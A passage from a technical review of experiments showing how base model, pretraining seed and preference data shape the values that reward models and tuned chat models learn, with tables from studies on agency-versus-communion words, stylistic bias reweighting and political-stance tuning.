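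Some models could still work out the correct answer. The three-billion-parameter Qwen model chose a wrong option on about 66% of test questions even though its written reasoning supported the correct answer, according to another language model acting as judge. A stricter check, which looked for the correct number in the reasoning, found this on 19% of questions.

The habit also spread to a question about values, which asked the models to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. After training, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model chose killing in 84% of samples when it was option A and in none when it was option B, which shows that the model had learned a preference for option A, not for killing.

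The seed used in pretraining can also affect what a model learns from later data, even among base models that seem equally good. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the positions of cities, changing only the initial weights and the order of the data. They then trained each one on a new task using groups of cities from either the Americas or the rest of the world, and tested it on groups that mixed the two. Final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, but accuracy on the mixed groups ranged from 7% to 50%. The seed used in the later training usually mattered much less. Training two weak models to match a strong model's internal representations raised their accuracy to 27% and 28%, while training them to match its predictions did not help. The experiment measured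 a skill rather than a preference.

### How much varied data it takes

Developers train large language models on far more varied data than any of these experiments used, and variety can remove the ambiguity. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough to make a large difference. Other cases needed much more variety. When Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, the agents went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The agents kept using location as a guide until the cheese's position varied across quite a large region around the corner.

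Dasgupta and colleagues found something similar when they trained an LSTM to classify film reviews as positive or negative. In the training data, the word "film" appeared in every review of one kind and in none of the other. When the word and the sentiment conflicted in a test, the network followed the sentiment only 19.7% of the time. The researchers also trained on reviews in which the word appeared in half of the first kind and none of the other, so that its absence no longer identified the label. The figure rose only to 30.1%, compared with 84% when no training review contained the word. A network could not fit this second set of reviews by relying on the word alone, but it could by combining the word with the sentiment.

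Larger models may also depend less on the seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) reset the last layers of two pretrained Qwen2.5 models with 80 seeds and trained them further on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When multiple-choice questions made up 10% of the mixture, the runs of the half-billion-parameter model split into two groups, one of which failed to learn the answer format. All the runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned it. This result again concerns a skill, and preferences may not follow the same pattern.

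The experiments show that models trained on identical data can learn different goals, and that architecture, pretraining and seed can each affect which goal a model learns. They cannot show how often this happens in large language models, because the researchers deliberately chose training data that fit two goals or rules equally well. Nobody has measured how many pairs of goals remain indistinguishable after training on trillions of words of diverse text. The risk is probably greater in preference tuning, where the data are much narrower.

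## Reward models trained on the same preference data from different base models

Developers turn a language model into a reward model by replacing the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number. Some have done this with more than one base model and trained each one on the same preference data. The base models differ in pretraining data, tokenizer, size and instruction tuning, but only slightly in architecture.

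### Scoring every one-word answer

A reward model scores only the responses it is given, so finding its highest-scoring response normally requires guessing which ones to try. In 2025, Christian and colleagues avoided this by scoring every token in the vocabulary as a one-token response, a method they call exhaustive token search. The method is impractical for longer responses, because the Llama vocabulary already gives about 16 billion two-token combinations.

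The "love" and "freedom" models from the opening case also differed in what they ranked lowest. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores mainly to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model gave them mainly to fragments of code. The 2025 paper suggests that training for harmlessness had more influence on one model and training for helpfulness on the other. But both models learned from the same preference data, so the base models are a likelier source of the difference. Both also gave very low scores to words for some minority groups. Christian and colleagues think this happened because such words appear disproportionately in rejected responses. If so, the models share this preference because they were trained on the same data.

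Across the whole vocabulary, the evidence for an effect of the base model was weaker. Among ten public reward models, sharing a base model accounted for 27% of the variation in how similarly two models ranked the tokens. Most of that variation could also be explained by the models' ranks on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. In a regression that included base model, developer, size and benchmark rank, only rank was clearly significant. Ten models are too few to separate these factors well, since three of the four Gemma-based models were in the benchmark's top five and all six Llama-based models ranked between 10th and 20th. The vocabulary also consists largely of code, punctuation and pieces of words, so a ranking of all of it has little to do with values.

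### Agency and communion in ten public models

In their 2026 paper, Christian and colleagues narrowed the comparison to words that psychologists had already sorted by value, using a dictionary with two broad categories. Agency covers the pursuit of individual goals, with words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability". Communion covers relationships with others, with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship". The dictionary lists word stems, and completing them automatically would have turned "win" into "winter", so the researchers wrote out 963 plausible words by hand.

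They then scored nouns from this list with ten leading reward models, four built on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3. They used 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, and took the median rank of each category. For "the best thing", agency words ranked higher in the Llama-based models and communion words ranked higher in the Gemma-based ones. For "the worst thing", the pattern reversed. The reversal matters because a model that always gave high scores to words like "success" would do so for both questions.

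The differences had an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.40 to 0.43, so the averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart. If the ranks follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen result from the group that favours a category will rank higher than one from the other group about 61% of the time, so the two groups overlap a great deal. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words. The Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, so they favour agency only in comparison with the Gemma-based models.

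A second dictionary, which covers five moral themes, gave less consistent results. When the question asked for "the best thing", Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about care, loyalty and sanctity lower. Only the difference for care words clearly reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. Llama-based models ranked authority words higher for both questions, which could reflect a general tendency to score such words highly rather than a preference for authority.

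The reward models in this survey differ in more than their base models. Their developers used different preference data and methods, and three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than eight billion. The survey establishes a pattern among public models, but something other than the base model could be the cause.

### Tracing the difference to the base models

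If the reward models inherited the difference, the language models they started from should show it too. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to 82 nouns from the dictionary, all of them single tokens in both vocabularies. Llama ranked the agency words higher than Gemma did, Gemma ranked the communion words higher, and the pattern again reversed for "the worst thing". The versions with only pretraining showed the same pattern, so the difference existed before any instruction tuning.

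In 2025, an earlier study by Christian and colleagues also suggested that reward models retain some of the language model's information about which words are likely. Common words tended to get higher scores. For the prompt about "the worst thing", this held in eight of the ten models even after they controlled for how positive or negative each word was.

To compare two language models over the whole vocabulary, the 2026 paper treats one as if it were a tuned version of the other. The formula for KL-penalised tuning can be rearranged to give the reward that would turn the first model into the second. Apart from a constant and a scale factor, this reward is log q − log p, where p is a token's probability in the first model and q its probability in the second. Used directly, this difference picks out junk. A token whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a million gets a score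 of 13.8, though neither model would ever produce it. A word that rises from 0.1 to 0.5 gets only 1.6. The researchers therefore multiply by the average of the two probabilities:

MWLR = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p).

They call this the mixture-weighted log ratio. The word now scores 0.48 and the junk token 0.000007. As a check, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". When they compared the copy with the original, the measure ranked all ten words at the top.

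With Gemma 2 2B as the first model and Llama 3.2 3B as the second, "Freedom" had the highest score of the 85,517 shared tokens. "Love" had the second lowest, just above the asterisks that mark bold text. The researchers repeated the comparison for every pairing of three Gemma 2 models and seven Llama 3 models. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21, and the gap generally grew with the size of either model. These are the scores when Llama 3.2 3B is the second model:

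| First model | "Freedom" | "Love" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.50 | −0.39 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.83 | −0.62 | 1.45 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.29 | −0.64 | 1.94 |

The gap also grows when a model becomes more certain of its answer, so a larger gap doesn't necessarily mean that larger models have more strongly opposed values. If the largest Gemma model outputs "Love" almost every time, the formula implies that Llama does so about 40% of the time and the smallest Gemma model about 77%. If Llama also outputs "Freedom" 30% of the time, the scores imply that Gemma's probability of "Freedom" falls from about 1.2% in the smallest model to 0.1% and then 0.005% in the larger ones. Each fall adds a lot to the gap, but hardly any user would notice the last one. The direction of the difference is therefore better established than its growth.

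### Training with identical data and settings

The most direct evidence comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves. They started from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same loss, learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data for both. They trained one pair on the full Skywork dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, and others on between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a separate collection, Unified Feedback. They saved the models every 1,000 steps and repeated the exhaustive search on each saved version.

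On the Skywork data, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four saved versions. It stabilised about a third of the way through training and never closed. As it narrowed, both models moved towards each other. The Gemma-based model raised agency words such as "choice" and lowered "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based one raised "families" and "marriages" and lowered "accuracy" and "decision".

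The amount of data mattered more than its source:

| Base models | Preference data | Gap at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 77,000 comparisons (Skywork) | narrower, but still open |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 comparisons (Unified Feedback) | mostly gone |
| Qwen and either of the others | up to 106,000 comparisons | still open |
| Llama and Gemma, trained by another group with a regulariser | more than 630,000 comparisons | large |

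Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more than Gemma did. Training it on the Skywork data did not reduce its distance from the other models and may have increased it. The figure of about 100,000 comparisons therefore applies to one pair of base models and one pair of categories, and is not a general threshold at which preference data override the base model.

The models in the last row belong to the same series as the "love" and "freedom" models in the opening case. Their developers added a penalty that preserves the base model's ability to generate text. Christian and colleagues suggest that the penalty could also preserve the base model's leanings, though they did not test it separately. The opening case may therefore be an unusually strong example of inheritance.

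More data also meant more updates. With two passes over the data and 16 comparisons per step, 13,000 comparisons give about 1,600 updates and 106,000 give about 13,000, so the experiment does not separate the effect of more varied data from the effect of more updates. The Skywork run is some evidence that the data mattered, since thousands of further updates on the same comparisons did not close the gap.

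### What the experiment isolates

The controlled runs rule out differences in preference data and tuning settings as the explanation. They don't isolate architecture, since Llama and Gemma differ much more in their training than in their design. Christian and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, and the results for the pretrained-only versions support this. But a difference that appears after pretraining could come from the choice of text, the training objective, the random seed or the network's design. The experiment is good evidence that the starting model influences preferences after tuning, but it barely indicates which of the model's properties is responsible.

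The tuning method may also have preserved the base model's leanings. The researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. A rank-32 correction to a 3,000-by-3,000 weight matrix is the product of a 3,000-by-32 matrix and a 32-by-3,000 matrix, so training adjusts 192,000 numbers instead of nine million. The learning rate was also a twentieth of the one they used to make Gemma answer with words like "obedience". Tuning all the weights, or using a higher learning rate, might erase more of the difference, but the paper does not test either.

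Using one-word answers is another limitation. Christian and colleagues acknowledge that this restricts the questions one can ask, but note that the results held across all 54 phrasings. They also point to searches for longer answers in the 2025 paper, which started from an arbitrary string and repeatedly swapped tokens to raise the score. Those searches produced similar answers, such as "LOVE" surrounded by asterisks. However, the two- and three-token searches described in the 2025 paper used only the Gemma-based "love" model, so they can't show whether the difference between Gemma and Llama also appears in longer answers.

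Another test in the 2025 paper gives some reason for doubt. The ten reward models ranked more than 7,000 Wikipedia topics, with titles averaging about two words, as answers to the question of what is the greatest thing, person or concept ever. Five models ranked "unconditional love" first, and at least three of those five were built on Llama.

The highest-scoring tokens in the controlled experiment also don't show the contrast between "love" and "freedom". After training on Skywork, the Llama-based model's top five were "groot", "LOVE", ".SUCCESS", "LIFE" and "imagination". The Gemma-based model's were two versions each of "Wonder" and "sonder", followed by "Possibility". ("Sonder" is a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own.) The difference in values is a tendency across many words, so a model's highest-scoring word is a poor guide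 to it.

Tokenizers also complicate the comparison. A word that is one token for Gemma may be several for Llama, and an exhaustive search of single tokens would then miss it in the Llama-based model. Christian and colleagues compare only shared tokens where the method requires it. This makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out some words, and tokens that only begin an answer remain ambiguous. For example, "Un" had the third-highest score for Llama over Gemma, and it could begin "Understanding" or "Unconditional love".

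No other group seems to have repeated the agency and communion experiment. The closest independent support is in *RewardBench 2* (2025), which had reward models rank responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models ranked the responses of their own base model, or a close relative of it, slightly higher than other reward models did. The base model had this effect independently of the training data. Because these were full responses, inheritance is less likely to be a quirk of one-word answers. But a reward model could favour its base model's responses because of their style, without sharing any preference between agency and communion.

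### Base models that differ only in their seed

Christian and colleagues trained their models with fixed random seeds and do not report how much the results vary between seeds. *Helping or Herding?*, a Google study, does repeat its training runs, though it does not measure values. It pretrained five copies of T5, an older transformer, at each of three sizes, then tuned each copy five times on the same preference data, which gave 25 reward models per size. For one task, the data recorded which assistant reply people found more helpful.

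The 25 models of a given size were about equally accurate on held-out human choices. To see how far they diverged elsewhere, the researchers gave pairs of them the same 16 responses and checked how often both picked the same one as the best. Two models choosing at random would agree about 6% of the time.

| Size of T5 | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 220 million parameters | 62% | 41% |
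| 770 million parameters | 58% | 41% |
| 3 billion parameters | 55% | 44% |

Reward models with the same architecture and preference data chose different responses more than half of the time when their base models had been pretrained on the same body of text with different seeds. The pretraining seed also determined which part of the text each base model was trained on, so the pretraining data were not strictly identical. Even reward models that shared a base model and differed only in their tuning seed disagreed a good deal.

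A difference between one Llama-based and one Gemma-based reward model could therefore be partly an accident of pretraining. Christian and colleagues argue against this explanation because the difference recurs across versions and sizes within each family. Their argument is reasonable, but models in a family are not independent. The two smaller Gemma 2 models were trained on a larger model's predictions, so they could have picked up values that it acquired by accident. Repeating the agency and communion test on the five T5 copies, whose weights are public, would show how much the seed can change a model's values.

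The T5 reward models also agreed on some preferences that the data did not clearly support. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained lists. When the researchers trained chat models with reinforcement learning against five reward models with different pretraining seeds, the share of responses with lists rose to roughly half for three of them. Averaging the five reward models did not prevent this, because it removes only the errors that the models do not share. All five were T5 models, however, so the result does not show whether reward models with another architecture would also favour lists.

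### The same change to the data, applied to different base models

Stylistic biases are also common across model families. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examined five reward models, including three from one training pipeline with different Llama and Qwen base models, and found persistent biases such as a preference for longer answers. If reward models on different bases share such a preference, the same change in the data might correct it in all of them. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, tested this by changing how much each comparison in the Skywork data counted during training.

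They measured the bias with RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs a correct response with an incorrect one and varies their style. The correct response is longer or more heavily formatted in the Easy split, while the incorrect response is in the Hard split. A reward model that favours long, formatted answers will therefore do well on Easy and badly on Hard.

To find out which training comparisons encourage the bias, the researchers started from a trained reward model built on Gemma 2 9B and sampled many slightly different settings of its weights. For each comparison z, they calculated

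χ(z) = −Cov( loss on a split, loss on z − average training loss ),

where Cov is the covariance across the sampled settings. If the settings that fit z unusually well also tend to do well on Hard, then χ(z) is negative for that split, and giving z more weight should lower the loss on Hard. From these values the researchers calculated the smallest adjustment to the weights of about 74,500 comparisons that should make the model worse on Easy and better on Hard. About 5% of the comparisons ended up with negative weights, and for these the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected responses.

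They retrained the Gemma 2 9B reward model on the reweighted data, then used the same data weights to train reward models from three other base models, all instruction-tuned. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five seeds.

| Base model | Easy, original data | Easy, reweighted | Hard, original data | Hard, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 85.8 | 68.1 | 41.5 | 57.6 |
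| Gemma 2 9B | 87.6 | 73.6 | 42.4 | 56.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 87.7 | 71.7 | 44.3 | 57.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 84.2 | 46.6 | 49.4 |

On the original data, all four reward models had a similar bias, with accuracies within about two points of each other on Easy and five on Hard. Unlike the ranking of agency and communion words, this preference was much the same in both families, probably because the data contain plenty of evidence about it. In public preference datasets, people choose the longer response 56% to 63% of the time, whereas few comparisons are likely to involve a choice between freedom and love.

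The reweighting raised accuracy on Hard by 13.6 to 16.0 points in the Gemma models, even though the largest has more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. In the Llama model, the gain was only 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6, so it may be close to zero. The tuning seed can't explain the difference between the two families, since accuracy on Hard with the original data varied by only one or two points between seeds. Overall accuracy barely changed in any of the models. In the Gemma models, a loss of accuracy on Easy mostly offset the gain on Hard, so the reweighting shifted a preference about style.

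Similar preferences can therefore depend on different parts of the same data. The Llama model may have learned its preference for long answers from different comparisons than the Gemma models did, which would explain why reducing the weight of Gemma's comparisons left Llama's preference largely in place. Another method, which suppresses formatting-related features inside the model, gained 9.2 points on Hard with a different reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B, so the bias in Llama is not simply harder to remove.

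Wang and colleagues describe Llama as a different architecture, but it also differs from Gemma in pretraining data and tokenizer, and it was the only model they tried from outside the Gemma family. They chose the reweighting strength by testing on Gemma 2 9B, and a stronger version might have worked better on Llama. Calculating the weights on Llama and applying them to Gemma would test whether each family responds mainly to weights calculated on its own models. The original calculation took about 2,000 hours on high-end processors, so repeating it would take a lot of computing but is feasible.

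## Chat models tuned on the same data from different base models

Reward models only score text, so the leanings they inherit may or may not show up in the words a chat model chooses when it answers a question. Several groups have tested this by tuning chat models from different base models on the same data.

### Honesty and kindness about a bad cake

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, gave language models a task that psychologists had designed for people. Someone has baked a cake and asks an expert how it tasted. The expert's real opinion is a rating from one to five stars. The model has to choose what the expert would say from four words, such as "terrible" and "amazing", and their negations. Calling a one-star cake "not amazing" is kinder than calling it "terrible", but less informative.

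An existing theory of polite speech treats each choice as a compromise between three aims. Informational utility is high when the listener can work out the true rating from the description. Social utility is the rating the listener will infer, so flattering descriptions score higher. Presentational utility is high when the speaker comes across as having a certain balance of honesty and kindness. That balance is φ, which runs from 0 (only kind) to 1 (only informative). The probability of choosing a description is

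P(description) ∝ exp( α [ ω_inf U_inf + ω_soc U_soc + ω_pre U_pre ] ),

where the ωs are the weights on the three aims and α sets how reliably the speaker picks the best option.

If the cake deserves one star, a listener who hears "terrible" gives the true rating a probability of 0.8 and expects 1.2 stars on average. A listener who hears "not amazing" gives it a probability of 0.3 and expects 2.3 stars. Informational utility is the logarithm of the probability, and social utility is the expected number of stars. If we leave out presentation and set α to 3, a speaker with weights of 0.8 on information and 0.2 on kindness chooses "terrible" over "not amazing" 84% of the time. A speaker with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 does so 31% of the time.

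To run this calculation in reverse, Murthy and colleagues counted how often a model chose each description at each rating, then estimated the values of φ, α and the weights that would make those choices most probable. They also asked each model which descriptions fit which ratings, because the calculation depends on how the model interprets the words.

They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both already instruction-tuned, and tuned each on two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. UltraFeedback uses synthetic feedback that rewards truthfulness and following instructions, while HH-RLHF uses human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. For each dataset they used both DPO and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm common in RLHF, which gave eight runs.

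The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. Both models put more weight on information when trained on UltraFeedback and more on kindness when trained on HH-RLHF. But with either dataset and either algorithm, Qwen still put more weight on information and less on presentation than Llama did.

The exception was φ, which was about 0.7 in all four PPO runs. Under DPO, Qwen's φ rose almost to 1 with both datasets, while Llama's stayed more balanced. One possible reason is that all four PPO runs used the same reward model, while DPO learned directly from two different datasets. This can only be part of the explanation, because the weights on the three aims still differed under the shared reward model.

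### Pretraining against instruction tuning

Qwen and Llama had received different instruction tuning before the experiment, so the lasting difference could come from that tuning or from pretraining. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated these two possible causes. They tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, using three random seeds for each combination.

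They then measured 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked a model what percentage of a budget it would allocate, both directly and after asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between the two answers, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Some of the biases, such as loss aversion, concern how a model chooses between options, though susceptibility to anchoring is not itself a preference.

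Each tuned model has a list of 32 scores, and the distance between two lists measures how much the models differ. If pretraining matters more than instruction data, models that share a pretrained model should be closer together than models that share a dataset. The silhouette score measures how well each grouping separates the models. For each model, a is its average distance to the others in its own group and b is its average distance to the other group. The score is the average of (b − a) / max(a, b), which is near 0 when the grouping is meaningless and near 1 when the groups are compact and far apart.

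| How the models are grouped | Distance within groups | Distance between groups | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| By pretrained model | 1.183 | 1.327 | 0.104 |
| By instruction data | 1.235 | 1.282 | 0.028 |
| At random | 1.253 | 1.267 | 0.014 |

The models grouped more by pretrained model than by instruction data, but both groupings were weak. Models with different pretraining were only about 12% further apart than models with the same pretraining. When Itzhak and colleagues compared scores on 6,000 individual scenarios instead of 32 averages, the silhouette scores were 0.066 for pretraining and 0.034 for instruction data. The title's claim that pretraining plants these biases is fair as a comparison of the two causes, but much of the variation between models comes from something else. Some of it is chance, since certain biases were near zero with one seed and much larger with another.

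OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture. T5 processes the prompt with one set of layers and generates the answer with another, while OLMo uses one set for both. Grouping the models by pretraining therefore also groups them by architecture. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other developers had tuned on Tulu-2 or ShareGPT. Those two models have very similar designs, so architecture is probably not the main cause.

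### Preference data with little contrast in values

Both experiments could mean that a base model's leanings resist later training, or that the later training contained little that would change them. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for the second explanation.

The researchers measured values through the stances that models take on 11 topics, with 50 questions per topic, such as whether a country should stop immigration. Each model answered each question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. The model's stance is the average of these probabilities. The researchers repeated the test during training to see when the stance changed and by how much.

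The starting models were Llama 3 and Qwen3 models that had only been pretrained. Most of the change in their stances came during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the training on example answers that instruction tuning usually involves. Fine-tuning on the WildChat dataset made both families more neutral on immigration, while fine-tuning on Alpaca made both more supportive. In the three-billion-parameter Llama model, WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, with most of the increase in the first tenth of training. Developers use these datasets to teach models to follow instructions, but 72% of WildChat's answers on the tested topics were neutral, often because GPT-3.5, which wrote them, had refused to take a position.

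Instruction data had a small effect on cognitive biases but a large one on stances, perhaps because the example answers show stances but usually not a tendency to anchor.

Preference tuning then had much less effect. After training on UltraFeedback, the probabilities of the three stances on abortion, immigration and climate action moved by at most 0.13 under DPO and 0.20 under PPO. The largest change was 0.27, under SimPO, a method similar to DPO that does not compare the model with its starting point. Bhatia and colleagues call these changes minimal, but 0.27 seems too large for that description.

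Their explanation is that the preferred and rejected answers in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF mostly take the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. Such pairs don't show which stance is better, much as the earlier pairs didn't show whether people preferred correctness or detail, so a tuned model may keep its earlier stance.

This explanation could also account for the reward models' differences over agency and communion. It applies less well to the cake experiment, where the two datasets did change the weights on honesty and kindness, but Qwen and Llama still differed.

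### Adding a strong contrast

If weak data explain the persistence, stronger data should make the models agree. Bhatia and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts from the two preference datasets, one supporting the relevant value and one opposing it. They tuned models on two versions of this dataset, one with the supporting answers labelled as better and one with the labels reversed.

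The table compares a Llama 3 model with three billion parameters and a Qwen3 model with four billion. Both were trained with SFT on WildChat, then with DPO on the synthetic data. Each number is the change in the probability of the stance labelled as preferred.

| Topic | Llama, support favoured | Qwen, support favoured | Llama, opposition favoured | Qwen, opposition favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
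| Abortion | +0.84 | +0.85 | +0.90 | +0.62 |
| Economic and social policy | +0.77 | +0.75 | +0.63 | +0.23 |
| Immigration | +0.53 | +0.56 | +0.46 | +0.16 |
| Climate action | +0.44 | +0.37 | +0.57 | +0.08 |
| Elections and politics | +0.20 | +0.52 | +0.37 | +0.16 |
| Average of all 11 topics | +0.42 | +0.44 | +0.49 | +0.23 |

Models that change by the same amount can still end with different stances, because they may have started in different places. For abortion, though, the changes are large enough to show roughly where the models finished. When the labels favoured support, both models ended with a probability of support between 0.84 and 1, so they were at most 0.16 apart.

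When the labels favoured opposition, Llama's probability of opposing abortion ended at 0.90 or higher, while Qwen's cannot have ended above about 0.70. Qwen's probability of a neutral answer fell by 0.88 in the other run, so it must have started at 0.88 or more, and its probability of opposition at 0.12 or less. The two models therefore finished at least 0.20 apart after training on the same prompts and answers.

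Bhatia and colleagues argue that DPO amplifies a stance the starting model already takes but only partly instils one it rarely takes. That fits Qwen, which moved about half as far towards opposition as towards support, but not Llama, which on average moved slightly further towards opposition. Both models were trained on the same instruction and preference data, so the difference between them probably comes from the pretrained models, which differ in pretraining data, size and design details.

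Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, likewise found that training on value-laden data made models from three families express the intended values more often, at least when a prompt also asked for the value. From existing preference datasets, they selected pairs in which only one answer expressed a given value, such as empathy or honesty, and always labelled that answer as better. They did this for 15 values and used DPO to train eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families.

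In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tuned four pretrained models from the Olmo 3 and Qwen3 families on one value at a time. They used 4,000 preference pairs with a clear contrast for each of 49 values, and tuning consistently moved the models towards the chosen value. One of the four, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each token, so the effect extends beyond the standard transformer. Both studies show that models move towards a target, but they don't show that the families end up with the same preferences.

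### Three families and eleven mixtures of opinion

A larger experiment does measure where the models finish. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used survey questions on which the majorities of two groups of Americans give different answers. They compared Democrats with Republicans, university graduates with people who had at most finished high school, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. For each comparison, they trained the models on half of the questions, in 25 paraphrases each, and kept the other half for testing.

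They then made 11 versions of the data, in which the first group's opinions made up 0%, 10% and so on up to 100% of the answers. On each version, they tuned three models that had only been pretrained: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B. Each model went through SFT alone, or SFT followed by DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the others.

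Their agreement score is the percentage of a model's answers that match the first group's majority, out of those that match either group's. The table averages this score over all the mixtures and tuning sequences. Since the mixtures average 50%, a model with no leaning of its own should score about 50.

| Agreement with | Llama, trained questions | Qwen, trained questions | OLMo, trained questions | Llama, new questions | Qwen, new questions | OLMo, new questions |
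|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 50.3 | 51.8 | 49.8 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 49.8 |
| Graduates | 51.1 | 48.3 | 49.1 | 48.9 | 56.5 | 52.9 |
| Evangelicals | 49.0 | 49.8 | 49.0 | 52.6 | 42.9 | 49.3 |

On the questions in the training data, the three families never differ by more than three points. On new questions, the differences are two to twelve times as large, and Qwen is always furthest from 50. Strong data can therefore bring families to nearly the same overall leaning on the questions it covers, but they can differ more on other questions.

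The differences on new questions are still modest. The largest, about ten points on religion, comes to roughly five of the 52 test questions. The differences also may not come from pretraining. Most of the tuning sequences began with the same round of SFT on balanced data, so a chance leaning from that round could have carried over into many of the results. The pretrained models don't provide a useful comparison, because before tuning they chose the first option on at least 95% of the questions.

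Two models with similar agreement scores may also give different answers. Each could side with Democrats on half of the questions, but on opposite halves. This matters less when agreement is nearly complete. When all of the training answers were Democratic or all were Republican, SFT brought Llama to within about 1% of complete agreement with that group, so another model with the same score would give almost all the same answers.

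### DPO, PPO and the order of training

The tuning method can matter more than the model family. Liu and colleagues found that tuning usually exaggerated imbalances in the training data. If 70% of the training answers were Democratic, for example, a model might side with Democrats on 85% of the questions, an amplification of 15 points. On trained questions, the average amplification ranged from 4 to 17 points across the five tuning sequences but only from 10 to 13 points across the three model families.

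Even with the same data, the effect of the training method depended on the model family. After SFT alone, all three families amplified the imbalance by similar amounts. When GRPO followed SFT, the average amplification was about 12 points for Llama and 13 for OLMo, but 2 for Qwen.

DPO and PPO differed little in the cake experiment. Murthy and colleagues suggest two reasons: they trained for only one pass through the data, and the reward model they used for PPO had been trained partly on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. The methods differed a great deal with the synthetic data in *Value Drifts*. When the labels favoured support for immigration, DPO raised the Llama model's probability of support by 0.53 and SimPO raised it by 0.15, while PPO did not raise it.

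Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to its penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and they found that weakening the penalty allowed larger changes. But their learning rate for DPO was also 20 times the one for PPO and SimPO, so part of the difference may come from the size of the updates. PPO doesn't always preserve a model's stance, either. In models that had been through SFT on Alpaca instead of WildChat, it raised opposition to progressive economic and social policies by 0.54. (The paper prints identical changes for Llama and Qwen in this condition, apparently by mistake, so these runs cannot be used to compare the families.)

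Liu and colleagues also tested whether later training could remove a preference that earlier training had created. They gave models different political leanings through SFT, then trained them again on each of the 11 mixtures. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mixture brought every model in all three families back to an even split. DPO on balanced data changed the Llama models' leanings little, and those with the strongest leanings needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach an even split. Here too the learning rates differed, and the SFT rate was 40 times the DPO rate.

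When both DPO and GRPO followed SFT, success depended on the model family as well as the order of the two methods. The table shows how many of the 11 starting models could not reach an even split with any mixture.

| Tuning after SFT | Llama | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, then GRPO | 4 of 11 | 5 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
| GRPO, then DPO | 3 of 11 | 7 of 11 | 0 of 11 |

A developer trying to remove an existing preference could therefore succeed with OLMo but fail with Qwen using the same data and the same sequence of methods.

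### Influence from data without opinions

Another experiment by Liu and colleagues casts doubt on the low-contrast explanation's assumption that data without a visible stance will not change a model's values. They had pairs of tuned Llama models with opposite leanings answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary tests, covering common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. They then trained smaller Llama, Qwen and OLMo models on those answers.

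None of the three tests is a survey of opinions, but small models trained on answers from a Llama model that leaned towards the first group sided more with that group than those trained on answers from a Llama model with the opposite leaning. This held for each test, each tuning sequence and each of the three model families when the researchers grouped the results by one of these factors at a time. The effect was weakest in Qwen. It also appeared on survey questions that the original Llama models had not been trained on. The format of the answers cannot fully explain the effect, because the mathematics answers were free text while the survey used numbered options.

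Comparing the stances of preferred and rejected answers may therefore underestimate how much a preference dataset can change a model's values. This matters especially for datasets such as UltraFeedback, which contain many answers written by other language models.

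## Whether deployed models give the same answers and make the same errors

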